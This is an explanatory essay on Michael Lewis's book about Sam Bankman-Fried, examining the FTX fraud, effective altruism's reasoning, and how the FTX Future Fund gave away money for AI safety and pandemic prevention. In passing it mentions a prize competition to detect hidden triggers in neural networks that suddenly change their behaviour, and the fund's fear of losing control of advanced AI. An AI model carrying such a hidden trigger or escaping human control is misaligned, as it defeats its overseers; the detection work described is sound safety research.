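# Michael Lewis's Going Infinite on the FTX Future Fund and existential-risk philanthropy

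## The book and the motive it gives for Bankman-Fried's fortune

*Going Infinite: The Rise and Fall of a New Tycoon* is a book by the American writer Michael Lewis about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2021 Bankman-Fried was the world's richest person under thirty, and he said he wanted vast wealth in order to reduce threats to human survival. The book came out on 3 October 2023, as his fraud trial opened in New York. Lewis was already well known for books about finance, including *Liar's Poker*, *The Big Short* and *Flash Boys*.

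In an interview that the Bloomberg Radio host Barry Ritholtz published as *Transcript*, Lewis recalled that a friend who was considering a deal with FTX asked him in September 2021 to assess its founder. A few weeks later Lewis took Bankman-Fried for a two-hour walk in the Berkeley hills, told his friend to go ahead, and asked whether he could come along and watch. By his own account, he then spent a year and a half as an observer. He said that FTX paid him nothing, that nobody there read the text before publication, and that he had to fight for access to only one part of the business.

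That access let Lewis question people whom the prosecution or the defence could not reach. It also left him fond of his subject, according to the London Review of Books reviewer, who knows Lewis. Lewis deliberately withheld judgement on whether Bankman-Fried was guilty. His book is therefore good evidence of what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues said about their aims, but weaker evidence of whether they meant it.

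### FTX, Alameda and the criminal case

Bankman-Fried ran two companies. He owned 90% of the first, Alameda Research, a trading firm founded in 2017. The second, FTX, followed in 2019 and was an exchange where customers deposited money and paid a fee on each cryptocurrency trade. FTX at first had no US dollar bank account, so customers wired their dollars to Alameda's accounts, and billions stayed there. When crypto prices fell in the spring of 2022, Alameda covered its losses with customer deposits ($8.6 billion, according to the London Review of Books). Customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, but it was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Two of his closest associates, Gary Wang, who wrote the exchange's code, and Caroline Ellison, a senior Alameda colleague and his former girlfriend, pleaded guilty and testified against him. The jury found him guilty on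 all seven counts on 2 November 2023, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Verdict Proceedings*, and in 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The court also upheld an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that prosecutors should not have shown the jury evidence of customers' losses and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for the government's reply. As of late October, the court had set no date to decide whether to hear the case. He maintains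 that he is innocent and that FTX suffered a bank run. FTX's bankruptcy estate has since announced payments that bring most customers to 105% of their approved claims, but those claims are valued at prices from the day of the bankruptcy filing, so customers missed the later rise in the market.

### Why he wanted the money

Lewis writes in his preface that Bankman-Fried needed "infinity dollars" because he planned to tackle the biggest existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Lewis lists nuclear war, pandemics far deadlier than Covid, and "artificial intelligence that turned on mankind and wiped us out". Unlike most people who set out to get rich, someone who means to protect the whole species cannot name a sum at which they would stop, and Lewis presents the fortune in that light from the start.

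In the autumn of 2012, William MacAskill, a 25-year-old philosopher at Oxford, wrote unexpectedly to Bankman-Fried, then a 20-year-old physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked to meet. MacAskill had helped to found effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways of helping others. He told Bankman-Fried and a small group of Harvard students that they would each work about 80,000 hours in their lives, and that they should judge those hours by the number of lives they saved.

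His advice was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The argument depends on who would otherwise do the work. A doctor who goes to a poor country saves lives, but another doctor would have filled the post and saved many of the same patients. If a banker who donates a salary had not taken the job, it would have gone to someone who kept the money, so nearly all of the good done by the donations would not have happened otherwise. Effective altruists put the cost of saving a life at $3,000 to $5,000, so a banker who donates $5 million over a career would save at least a thousand people. Bankman-Fried told Lewis that this seemed "obviously right" to him and that it gave him something practical to do.

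That same autumn, Bankman-Fried applied to Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm that tests applicants with betting games whose rules change as they play. He found that he was better at these games than at anything he had done before. He worked there from 2014 to 2017 without taking a day off and gave away at least half of what he earned, mostly to animal welfare.

Trading and altruism both involved reasoning about expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. A trader who keeps taking bets with positive expected value, and never stakes too much on one of them, should make a profit. Applied to charity, the method can favour very long shots. The London Review of Books gives the example of a donor with $25,000 and a project that has one chance in a billion of saving all seven billion people on earth. At $5,000 a life,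 ordinary aid would save five people. The project would save seven in expectation, so it ranks higher, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The expected values grow further under longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority, because it also counts the later generations who would never live if a catastrophe ended humanity.

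In 2017 Bankman-Fried, who knew next to nothing about cryptocurrency, calculated that a firm using Jane Street's methods might make a million dollars a day trading it. People were trading roughly a billion dollars' worth a day, and prices differed widely between countries. He thought his estimate looked crazy, cut it by a factor of ten, and started Alameda. Effective altruists lent most of the capital and made up the early staff. Lewis explains this by how easy crypto is to steal. Any employee could have sent it to a private account, and a shared moral mission gave Bankman-Fried people he could trust.

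The preface's account of Bankman-Fried's motive fits the man Lewis met in 2021, a few months before the FTX Future Fund began to make grants for the long-term future, but it is a doubtful guide to what drove him in 2012 or 2017. Lewis told Ritholtz that when Bankman-Fried was planning Alameda, his financial ambition was already limitless because he wanted to save humanity from existential risk. But a few minutes later Lewis said that the effective altruists around Alameda were then "pretty focused" on people already alive, for instance through public health in Africa, and had not yet turned to future generations. Bankman-Fried's own donations had gone mainly to animal causes. Throughout those years he held to the rule of making as much money as possible for whatever cause he calculated should come first, though that cause changed.

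### Whether he meant it

Lewis believes that the motive was real. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and his agreement carries some weight because he thinks that Bankman-Fried fooled Lewis about the fraud. Mowshowitz argues that a man who only wanted to look generous would have found a cheaper way, and he cites Alameda's finances in 2018. The firm made $30 million that year on $40 million of capital. Its lenders took half, pay and severance used up $5 million, and other expenses used up another $5 million. After tax, Alameda gave $1.5 million to effective altruist causes, even though it was badly short of cash and paying 50% interest on its loans.

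At 50% interest, keeping the $1.5 million and borrowing that much less would have saved Alameda $750,000 in a year, so the gift did have a real cost. But the argument leaves out that the lenders were mostly rich effective altruists, who had just cut their loans from about $170 million to $40 million after half the staff walked out. Some of the departing managers had told them that Bankman-Fried was faking his commitment to the movement. If Alameda had then given nothing, it would have seemed to prove the managers right. The gift was less than 4% of the $40 million that depended on the lenders' goodwill, so even a cynic might have thought it worth the money.

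Bankman-Fried's years at Jane Street are better evidence that he was sincere. He gave away half his pay for three years, when he had no investors to reassure and no staff to recruit. Lewis also prints a passage that Bankman-Fried wrote after the walkout, in which he worried that he had damaged the EA community and judged that his net effect on the world so far was probably negative. This also suggests sincerity, unless he wrote it to win people back.

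People who worked with Bankman-Fried disagreed about his motives. One former Alameda colleague came to think he cared more about power than about doing good. Tara Mac Aulay, who helped run the firm in its first months, decided he was dishonest and manipulative, while another manager, Ben West, thought him well-intentioned and terrible at his job. The claim about power is hard to test because his plan for doing good also required power. Someone who wants infinite money to prevent pandemics will build a fortune in much the same way as someone who wants it for its own sake. Their behavior would differ only when giving money away reduced their power, as it did early on with the Jane Street donations and perhaps the 2018 gift.

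In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried messaged Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, apparently thinking he was off the record. He said of his ethical commitments, "Man, all the dumb shit I said. It's not true, not really." Sceptics took this as a confession that his altruism had been an act. The reviewer for the London Review of Books doubts that, and connects the message with private notes from years earlier in which Bankman-Fried wrote that he felt no happiness or love and that his empathy was fake. On this reading, he had no moral compass of his own and had borrowed one from effective altruism.

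Ellison's testimony suggests another way to read the messages. She told the court that Bankman-Fried rejected attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that for him "the only moral rule that mattered was doing whatever would maximise utility", utility being the total of well-being in the world. A person who believes that can sincerely want to save humanity and still regard his public talk of integrity as a performance. If she described him accurately, what he wrote to Piper is weak evidence that his altruism was insincere, but a very good reason to distrust anything else he said.

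It also makes the altruism look worse. David Z. Morris, a journalist who has written a book on the case, thinks the ideology itself helped cause the fraud. The London Review of Books shows how it could have. Suppose Bankman-Fried had an even chance of making $100 billion to give away and an even chance of prison and ruin. The expected value is $50 billion, more than twice the $22.5 billion that *Forbes* thought he was worth in 2021, so by his own standards it would have been wrong to refuse. Subtracting the customers' expected losses, half of $8.6 billion, still leaves more than $45 billion. The bet looks good because the calculation assumes that the last billion given away does as much good as the first. If the most useful projects are funded first and later billions do much less good, an even chance of losing everything is a bad bet for a man who already has $22.5 billion.

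Wang testified that as early as 2019 Bankman-Fried had him put secret code into FTX's software that let Alameda take customer deposits. This was long before the losses of 2022, so it fits a standing willingness to use other people's money better than it fits a single desperate gamble. Yet the doctrine cannot be the whole explanation, because the managers who left Alameda in 2018 were also effective altruists and could do the arithmetic as well as he could. West told Lewis that the stakes felt high because the couple of hundred million dollars they might lose would otherwise have gone to solving the world's problems. The managers wanted to stop trading until they knew where the money was, but Bankman-Fried wanted to carry on.

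## How the FTX Future Fund gave money away

In late February 2022, Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Foundation, launched the Future Fund to make grants and investments that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) promised to spend at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, also contributed large sums.

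Four people were responsible for giving the money away. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who ten years earlier had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn to give. Their interests included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biorisk (chiefly pandemics, natural or engineered), economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself. When a reader asked how economic growth compared with AI or biosecurity, the fund answered that it had "a more robust interest in neglected existential risks", though its staff disagreed about the exact order.

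### The penthouse meeting

Late in the book, Lewis describes a meeting held a few weeks before FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Bankman-Fried's top lieutenants, all effective altruists, discussed what their giving should achieve. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) summarises the scene as two nights of talk about future pandemics and artificial intelligence in a penthouse near FTX's headquarters in the Bahamas. Lewis writes that they wanted to "do their bit to save the species".

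Lewis writes that the Future Fund's team received nearly two thousand proposals in a year. They could not evaluate most of them, and a proper review would have needed a large staff. They decided that conventional philanthropy was "kind of dumb" and looked for experts to give the money away for them. Over six months, FTX emailed a hundred people who knew a lot about pandemic prevention and AI. Lewis sums up the offer as "here's a million dollars, no strings attached". Bankman-Fried told him that they tried not to be "very judgy" about how the experts used the money, but might not give them any more.

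### Three ways of giving

The fund's own accounts are less dramatic. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the fund's first four months. The fund made them through three channels, which differed greatly in grant size and in the causes they supported.

| Channel | Number | Money | Average | To AI | To biorisk | To effective altruism |
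|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | $11M | $1M | $7M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $390,000 | $5M | $12M | $3M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | $5M | $18M | $24M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $500,000 | $20M | $30M | $34M |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly. The averages are calculated from the rounded totals.)

Regranting means giving outside individuals a budget from which they recommend grants. The fund hoped people with their own contacts and local knowledge would find projects a small team would never hear about. It started with about 20 regrantors in late February, expanded to more than 100 in early April, and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

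A regrantor looked for a promising person or project, handled the correspondence, and sent the fund a recommendation. As the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explains, the staff then checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable mission. They were less likely to approve organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted to find new things. They usually decided within 72 hours, and if they approved, the fund paid the grantee. It also paid regrantors according to the number and quality of their grants, and gave more money to some who had spent their whole budget. But by June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

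The open call worked more like an ordinary grant competition. Anyone could apply between 28 February and 21 March, and the fund received over 1,700 applications. Reviewers scored each one out of ten. The fund looked fairly closely at the roughly one-fifth that scored six or more, and funded 18% of those. In all, it funded 69 applications, or 4% of the total.

The open call disappointed the people who ran it. They had hoped to reach technology founders who were sympathetic to their aims but had never worked on them, but most of the good applications came from people already in the field or in the effective altruism community. The work also took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. One commenter on the update suggested that the test had been unfair, since three weeks gave outsiders with full-time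 jobs very little time to come up with a fundable project.

The staff found the remaining 25 grants and investments themselves, and these account for more than half of the money. Beckstead and his colleagues had expected the best of these projects to find funding anyway, and said that their experience was consistent with this. That is awkward for effective altruists, whose case for earning to give counts only the good that would not otherwise have happened. By that test, the fund put most of its money where it may have made the least difference, although any funder it replaced could spend its own money on something else.

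### AI, biorisk and the movement itself

AI received 76 of the 262 grants, more than any other cause, but only $20 million, about 15% of the money. Biorisk received $30 million in 30 grants. A single $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants, accounts for the difference. Such a small gap is poor evidence that the fund cared more about pandemics than about AI. Early vaccine trials are also expensive, while many of the AI grants paid for one person's time or a prize.

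The largest AI grant the update describes was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted people to be able to supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, because checking only the final answer becomes harder as systems become more capable. The mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for work at Cornell University on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A smaller grant of $50,000 paid for prizes in a competition to detect whether a neural network contains a hidden trigger that would suddenly change its behavior.

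In biorisk, SecureBio received $1.2 million to hire staff. It was working on an early warning system for new outbreaks and on screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody could buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Justin Mares, an entrepreneur, received $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses.

The regrantors gave over a third of their money to AI, while the staff-led channel gave about 7%, in a single grant. The staff may have been just as worried about AI, since they had chosen the regrantors and knew that many of them would support it. The categories may also leave out some relevant spending. Longview Philanthropy, for example, received $15 million to regrant to nuclear weapons policy, research on global priorities and other longtermist causes. The $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic was a separate investment, 25 times the size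 of all the fund's AI grants by June.

Effective altruism itself received the most money, $34 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, received about $14 million of that. Morris, in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, puts the total for such organisations, including Longview, at $36.5 million by mid-2022. He objects that the money developed the movement without directly helping anyone else, and that MacAskill led several of the organisations.

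The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a longtermist could answer that recruits will go on to do the direct work. But that is hard to test, and it would justify almost any spending on recruitment. The conflict of interest is more serious. MacAskill was on the fund's four-person team, and an ordinary foundation would be expected to explain how it kept a team member out of decisions about his own organisations.

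### How accurate Lewis is

Lewis gets the number of regrantors about right. His figure of a million dollars each is also a fair average, since the fund set aside over $100 million for just over 100 people. But the budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million, with more of them near the low end, so the typical regrantor had less than a million to give.

The regrantors never held the money. They recommended grants, which the fund could refuse, so "no strings attached" is wrong as a description of the rules. In practice, however, the fund's control was loose. The staff approved recommendations unless they found a problem, and they reported finding few that looked harmful or inappropriate. They also thought that about 80% of the money had gone to projects they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor.

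Lewis's claim that the donors had stopped giving the money away themselves is more misleading. By June, regrantors had made nearly two-thirds of the grants but handled less than a quarter of the money, while staff-led grants accounted for 55%. The fund also launched regranting at the same time as the open call, so it cannot have invented regranting in response to the flood of proposals. Lewis is right about the fund's enthusiasm for regranting, which Beckstead and his colleagues said was the model that excited them most.

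The yearly totals in the book are harder to check. Lewis puts them at $30 million for 2021, $300 million for 2022 and as much as $1 billion for 2023. The Future Fund did not exist in 2021, so he was probably counting the whole FTX Foundation, which also made grants outside the fund. Fortune (2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), from the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, attributes that $160 million to the staff alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors.

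At that pace, the fund would have committed between $270 million and $350 million by the end of December, so Lewis's $300 million for 2022 is believable even without counting the rest of the foundation's giving. That total would still have counted promises, some of which the fund never paid, and the $1 billion for 2023 was only a plan.

### The argument over speed

The fund moved so fast because it expected to have far more money to give in later years, and its main goal for 2022 was to find out which methods could handle large sums. If a small, cautious trial had failed, the staff might not have known whether the method was bad or the trial was too small. They wanted "bold and decisive tests", so that a failure would convince them to try something entirely different.

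Speed could also matter to grant recipients. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach's job offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

Bankman-Fried defended the waste that came with this approach. He told Lewis that throwing away a quarter of the money would be "very sad", but worth it if it tripled the effectiveness of the rest. Three-quarters of the money at three times the effect would do 2.25 times as much good, but the fund had no evidence that speed tripled effectiveness. The calculation also leaves out any harm a bad grant could do beyond wasting money.

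Mowshowitz thinks that regranting was a good idea and would have worked well with a select few people, but that giving budgets to so many may have done more harm than good. He had heard that practically any 19-year-old could get $50,000 to move to Berkeley and think about AI safety. He thinks such easy money encourages people to fake the work and attracts those who only want the money.

His story about the 19-year-olds is hearsay, and the student grants in the fund's update were smaller than those he described. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety. The 119 grants below $50,000 came to about $2 million, less than 2% of the total. Even if most of them achieved nothing, the financial loss was small, but that does not address his worry about the kind of people the money would attract.

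Ricki Heicklen, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, describes first-hand how the money attracted people. In May 2022 she needed a job and saw that the quickest way to get a good one in effective altruism was to go to the Bahamas. Within two weeks of her trip, she had a position at a new nonprofit funded by the FTX Foundation. She was well qualified and believes the organisation benefited from hiring her. But she also thinks the incentives probably compromised her judgement, and wonders whether she would otherwise have paid more attention to her suspicions about FTX.

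The fund's secrecy about its regrantors could have made such personal connections more valuable. Commenters on the June update defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would otherwise pester and flatter the regrantors. One of them admitted that private regranting also carried a risk of nepotism and could reward people for socialising in the right places. The open call had offered some protection because strangers could apply, but the fund had no plans to repeat it in the next few months.

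Heicklen, who has devoted her life to reducing existential risk, also objects that it was often unclear how large the projects' effects were, or even whether they were good or bad. This would be a problem even if every applicant were honest. A charity that treats a disease can count its patients, but a project that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by a tiny amount may never have a visible result. Lewis himself writes that "no one actually knows what the odds of any of these things are". Grants to find and train talented people are even harder to judge, because the benefits may take decades to appear.

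This weakens the fund's case for its experiments. The fund judged the three channels largely by things it could measure, such as how quickly it made decisions, how much staff time they took and whether it had found new people. These don't measure whether the grants made a catastrophe any less likely. In June, with $132 million already committed, the staff were still working on a standard way to estimate how cost-effective their grants were.

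## Pandemics and AI: the Oregon campaign, the Anthropic stake and the AI prize

In the spring of 2022, Bankman-Fried spent heavily to get Carrick Flynn into Congress because Flynn wanted to prevent pandemics. Unlike most grants to prevent a catastrophe, the campaign had a result that anyone could check. Lewis counts the attempt among "the most spectacular failures in the history of political manipulation".

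### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Flynn worked on policy in Washington and had never run for office. According to Lewis, Bankman-Fried most valued his "total command of and commitment to pandemic prevention", and then the fact that he was an effective altruist. Flynn had asked other effective altruists whether he should run for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's sixth district. None of them saw a good reason for him not to try, although he was terrified of public speaking, took criticism badly and looked like an outsider.

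Bankman-Fried also thought that politics was cheap. Lewis explains that a president and Congress direct about $15 trillion of spending in a four-year term, but all the presidential and congressional candidates in 2016 together spent only $6.5 billion. That is about $2,300 of public money for every dollar of campaign money. "People are underdoing it," Bankman-Fried told him. By that reasoning, a few million dollars was a small price for electing a member of Congress who would prioritize pandemic prevention. But the ratio is an average, so it is weak evidence of what one more dollar can buy in a single district where voters have already seen the advertisements.

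Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried largely funded, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. Voters complained of overflowing mailboxes and said they couldn't bear another of his television ads. His rivals attacked him as an outsider backed by crypto money, and he walked out of a debate. In May he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who received about twice as many votes.

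Lewis writes that Bankman-Fried "didn't mind all that much" and concluded that no amount of money could get some candidates elected. Mowshowitz thinks Bankman-Fried missed the more important lesson that the campaign had damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him, including effective altruists. Mowshowitz adds that the bet looks even more foolish in the book than it did at the time. The loss alone doesn't show that the bet was bad, since nobody knew the result the night before and a committed advocate in Congress would have been very valuable. Still, Bankman-Fried concluded only that the money was useless, while the complaints suggest that beyond some point it was losing Flynn votes.

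### The rest of the political money

Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, the organisation through which much of the political money passed. Bankman-Fried told Lewis about someone who politely refused FTX's money because he had found another funder, who turned out to be Gabe.

In her review for Asterisk, Heicklen counts only 14 mentions of Gabe's name in the book, against 90 for Nishad Singh. In his only quotation, Gabe more or less says that he barely knew his brother. Heicklen suspects that people's prominence in the book depends on how freely they talked to Lewis. If so, Gabe's small part is poor evidence that pandemic lobbying mattered little to Bankman-Fried, since it may only mean that Gabe was careful about what he told Lewis.

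Bankman-Fried's political spending went beyond pandemics. Lewis reports that he planned to give $15 million to $30 million to Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, to defeat candidates close to Donald Trump in the 2022 Senate races. Mowshowitz points to a confirmed $10 million donation to One Nation, a group allied with McConnell. In a passage that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reprints, Lewis writes that Bankman-Fried put Trump's attacks on the government and on elections "on the same list as pandemics and artificial intelligence and climate change".

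Bankman-Fried considered paying Trump not to run for president. Bankman-Fried's team reported a price of $5 billion, though Lewis says he doesn't know how true this is. Lewis told Daugherty (2024), in *‘Going Infinite’ by Michael Lewis ’82*, that he assumed the number came from talks between Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, and Donald Trump Jr. Lewis had told Bankman-Fried at the time that the idea was stupid, because Trump could take the money and still run for president.

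This would be a strange list of existential risks. A stolen election would be a disaster for the United States, but it would not by itself end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Someone could argue that Trump was an indirect threat, because a country with a broken government would handle a pandemic or dangerous AI badly. Lewis's sentence puts all four on the same level, so a reader cannot tell which of them Bankman-Fried thought could kill everyone.

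### The stake in Anthropic

In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led an investment round in Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded the year before to build AI systems and study how to make them safe. He invested $500 million, roughly 50 times what his committee spent on Flynn.

Lewis presents the investment as an example of how Bankman-Fried made decisions, and says he made it "apparently without bouncing the idea off anyone else". Ramnik Arora, FTX's head of product, remembered telling him afterwards, "We don't know a fucking thing about this company." Lewis was right to hedge with "apparently", because when Anthropic announced the round, it named Ellison and Singh among the other investors. At least two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues therefore knew about the deal, even if they only followed his lead. Arora's remark shows that Bankman-Fried hadn't consulted him, but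 not that nobody at FTX understood what Anthropic was for.

Lewis returns to the investment after the bankruptcy, when he talks to John Ray, the lawyer who took over FTX. Ray thought Bankman-Fried had thrown money around to buy friends, and he gave Anthropic as an example: "It's just a bunch of people with an idea. Nothing." Mowshowitz replies that Ray knew nothing about AI and that the stake was obviously a very good financial investment. He grants that people invest in AI companies partly for access, but finds Ray's theory plainly ridiculous.

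Mowshowitz considers the investment arguably the most important decision Bankman-Fried ever made. He thinks it outweighs all the rest of Bankman-Fried's altruism, but he doesn't know whether it made human survival more or less likely. The case in favour is that a company worried about AI risk can study the most capable systems at first hand and show other developers how to be careful. The case against is that the company adds to the competition, which pushes every developer to move faster. If the case against is right, the $500 million increased the danger it was meant to reduce, whereas funding a vaccine that fails only wastes the money.

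Anthropic's purpose and its other investors suggest that Bankman-Fried invested at least partly out of concern about AI. Another investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had put money into the early Alameda and has long funded work on existential risk. The Future Fund also made investments alongside its grants. Other facts suggest a financial bet rather than philanthropy. Bankman-Fried received shares that he could sell, and Lewis counts his private investments separately from the loans that paid for political and charitable donations.

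Profit and AI safety are hard to separate as motives for the Anthropic investment because Bankman-Fried was earning to give, so a good return served his altruism even if the company did nothing for safety. The two would have been distinguishable only if he had accepted a lower return to make AI safer or turned down a profitable AI company because he thought it dangerous, and buying Anthropic shares didn't require him to choose between them.

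The investment paid off for FTX's creditors. The bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest over the following months, for about $1.3 billion in total. Lewis told Daugherty that Bankman-Fried had bought 20% of Anthropic, but by early 2024 the estate owned just under 8%, after the company had issued new shares to other investors. In February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If new shares had halved the estate's percentage by then, the holding would still have been worth about $15 billion, more than eleven times what the estate received. But the estate had creditors to repay and could hardly keep their money in a single start-up for years.

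The profit doesn't excuse the fraud. Lewis thought it unfair to imprison Bankman-Fried for decades if customers got their money back. But lawyers told him that the judge would give Bankman-Fried no more credit for the gains than he would give a bank robber who used the stolen money to buy a winning lottery ticket. The share price also doesn't show whether Anthropic made the world safer.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

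In September 2022, the Future Fund (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. It thought it might be wrong to focus on AI at all, or might need to focus on it much more or take a different approach. It worried that people might lose control of advanced AI and that a small group might use it to seize power.

The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The fund published its estimates and promised $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of them to a stated threshold.

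| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The third estimate is conditional, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives. If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe is 20% of 15%, or 3%. With both lower thresholds it would be 0.7%, and with both upper thresholds nearly 16%. If an argument had moved the fund from the bottom of that range to the top, the problem would have looked more than twenty times as serious, which would clearly have affected the fund's budget. By June the fund had given $20 million to AI projects, so half a million dollars was a reasonable amount to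 pay to learn that it had the odds badly wrong.

It is harder to tell whether a good argument had persuaded the fund, because nobody could check a forecast about 2043 before the fund paid the prize. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), the fund therefore also planned to consult a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, chosen by the company Good Judgment Inc. This gave entrants some protection against judges who already had strong opinions, though people who can predict next year's elections may not be as accurate about a technology that doesn't yet exist.

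FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the announcement, and the contest ended when the fund did. Open Philanthropy (2022) soon promised its own contest, saying it wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered much smaller prizes, $225,000 across six winners, and asked about the same two issues, AGI by 2043 and loss of control. It accepted work published since the day Beckstead had announced the original prize, partly to encourage people to finish entries they had started for the Future Fund.

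One of the first prizes, worth $50,000, went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. They reasoned that if investors expected AI to make everyone far richer or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to pay higher long-term interest rates, after inflation, to attract money. Rates weren't high enough to suggest that investors expected either outcome. The argument is only as reliable as investors' judgement, and they may not have thought much about the question.

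Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own views. The typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the typical AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate. Their estimates aren't directly comparable with the fund's 15%, which is conditional on AGI arriving and includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

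The contest supports Lewis's remark that nobody knows the odds of such catastrophes, since the fund would hardly have offered $1.5 million to correct numbers it was sure of. But the people giving away the money still believed there was a 15% chance of disaster, given AGI, which is very different from a vague fear of remote possibilities. Mowshowitz quotes Lewis's account of the fund's regranting at length without mentioning the prize, though Lewis may still have covered it.

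### "Future children in another galaxy"

Lewis does offer an explanation of why effective altruists came to care about such risks. He marvels that the movement "turned its back on living people without bloodshed". One might have expected people who had made sacrifices to save poor children in Africa to rebel when the cause became "future children in another galaxy". They didn't, he argues, because ordinary feeling had never mattered much to them and "what mattered was the math".

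Mowshowitz objects that AI and pandemics threaten people alive now and their children, and that the risks are large enough to justify the work without counting anyone in the distant future. He says he works on AI risk so that he and everyone else will have grandchildren. He also denies that effective altruists abandoned the poor, since some still work on global poverty.

The arithmetic partly supports him. The one-in-a-billion project in the London Review of Books beat ordinary aid even counting only people alive today, and the fund's own odds were much higher. A 3% chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean an expected 240 million deaths. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million, although if the catastrophe came close to 2100, many of the dead would be people not yet born today.

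A donor cares how much of that risk the money can remove. At $5,000 per life saved, ordinary aid could have saved 4,000 people with the $20 million the fund gave to AI. To do as well for people now alive, the AI grants would have had to lower the chance of extinction in their lifetimes by one in two million, a change too small for anyone to measure. Counting future generations makes the required change much smaller, so longtermism matters most when a donor doubts that a grant will do much.

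So Mowshowitz shows that a person can worry about AI without being a longtermist, but he doesn't show that Bankman-Fried wasn't one. Bankman-Fried's fund was openly longtermist. When he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth, he wrote of a duty to "the long run aggregate utility of the world", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Lewis describes longtermism fairly but wrongly treats it as the only reason to worry about AI, which makes concern about the coming decades sound like a pastime for people who care more about the distant future than about Africa today.

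That impression can spread. In the *Going Infinite* episode of If Books Could Kill, a podcast about popular books, the host who had read Lewis explains that effective altruists moved from mosquito nets to the largest threats to humanity, and that Bankman-Fried believed the largest was AI. His co-host, Michael Hobbes, replies that nobody can predict what will happen in 5,000 years. The Future Fund's contest question was about 2043. Hobbes had not read the book and was reacting to a summary, so Lewis isn't to blame for the number, but Lewis's phrase "another galaxy" encourages the same mistake.

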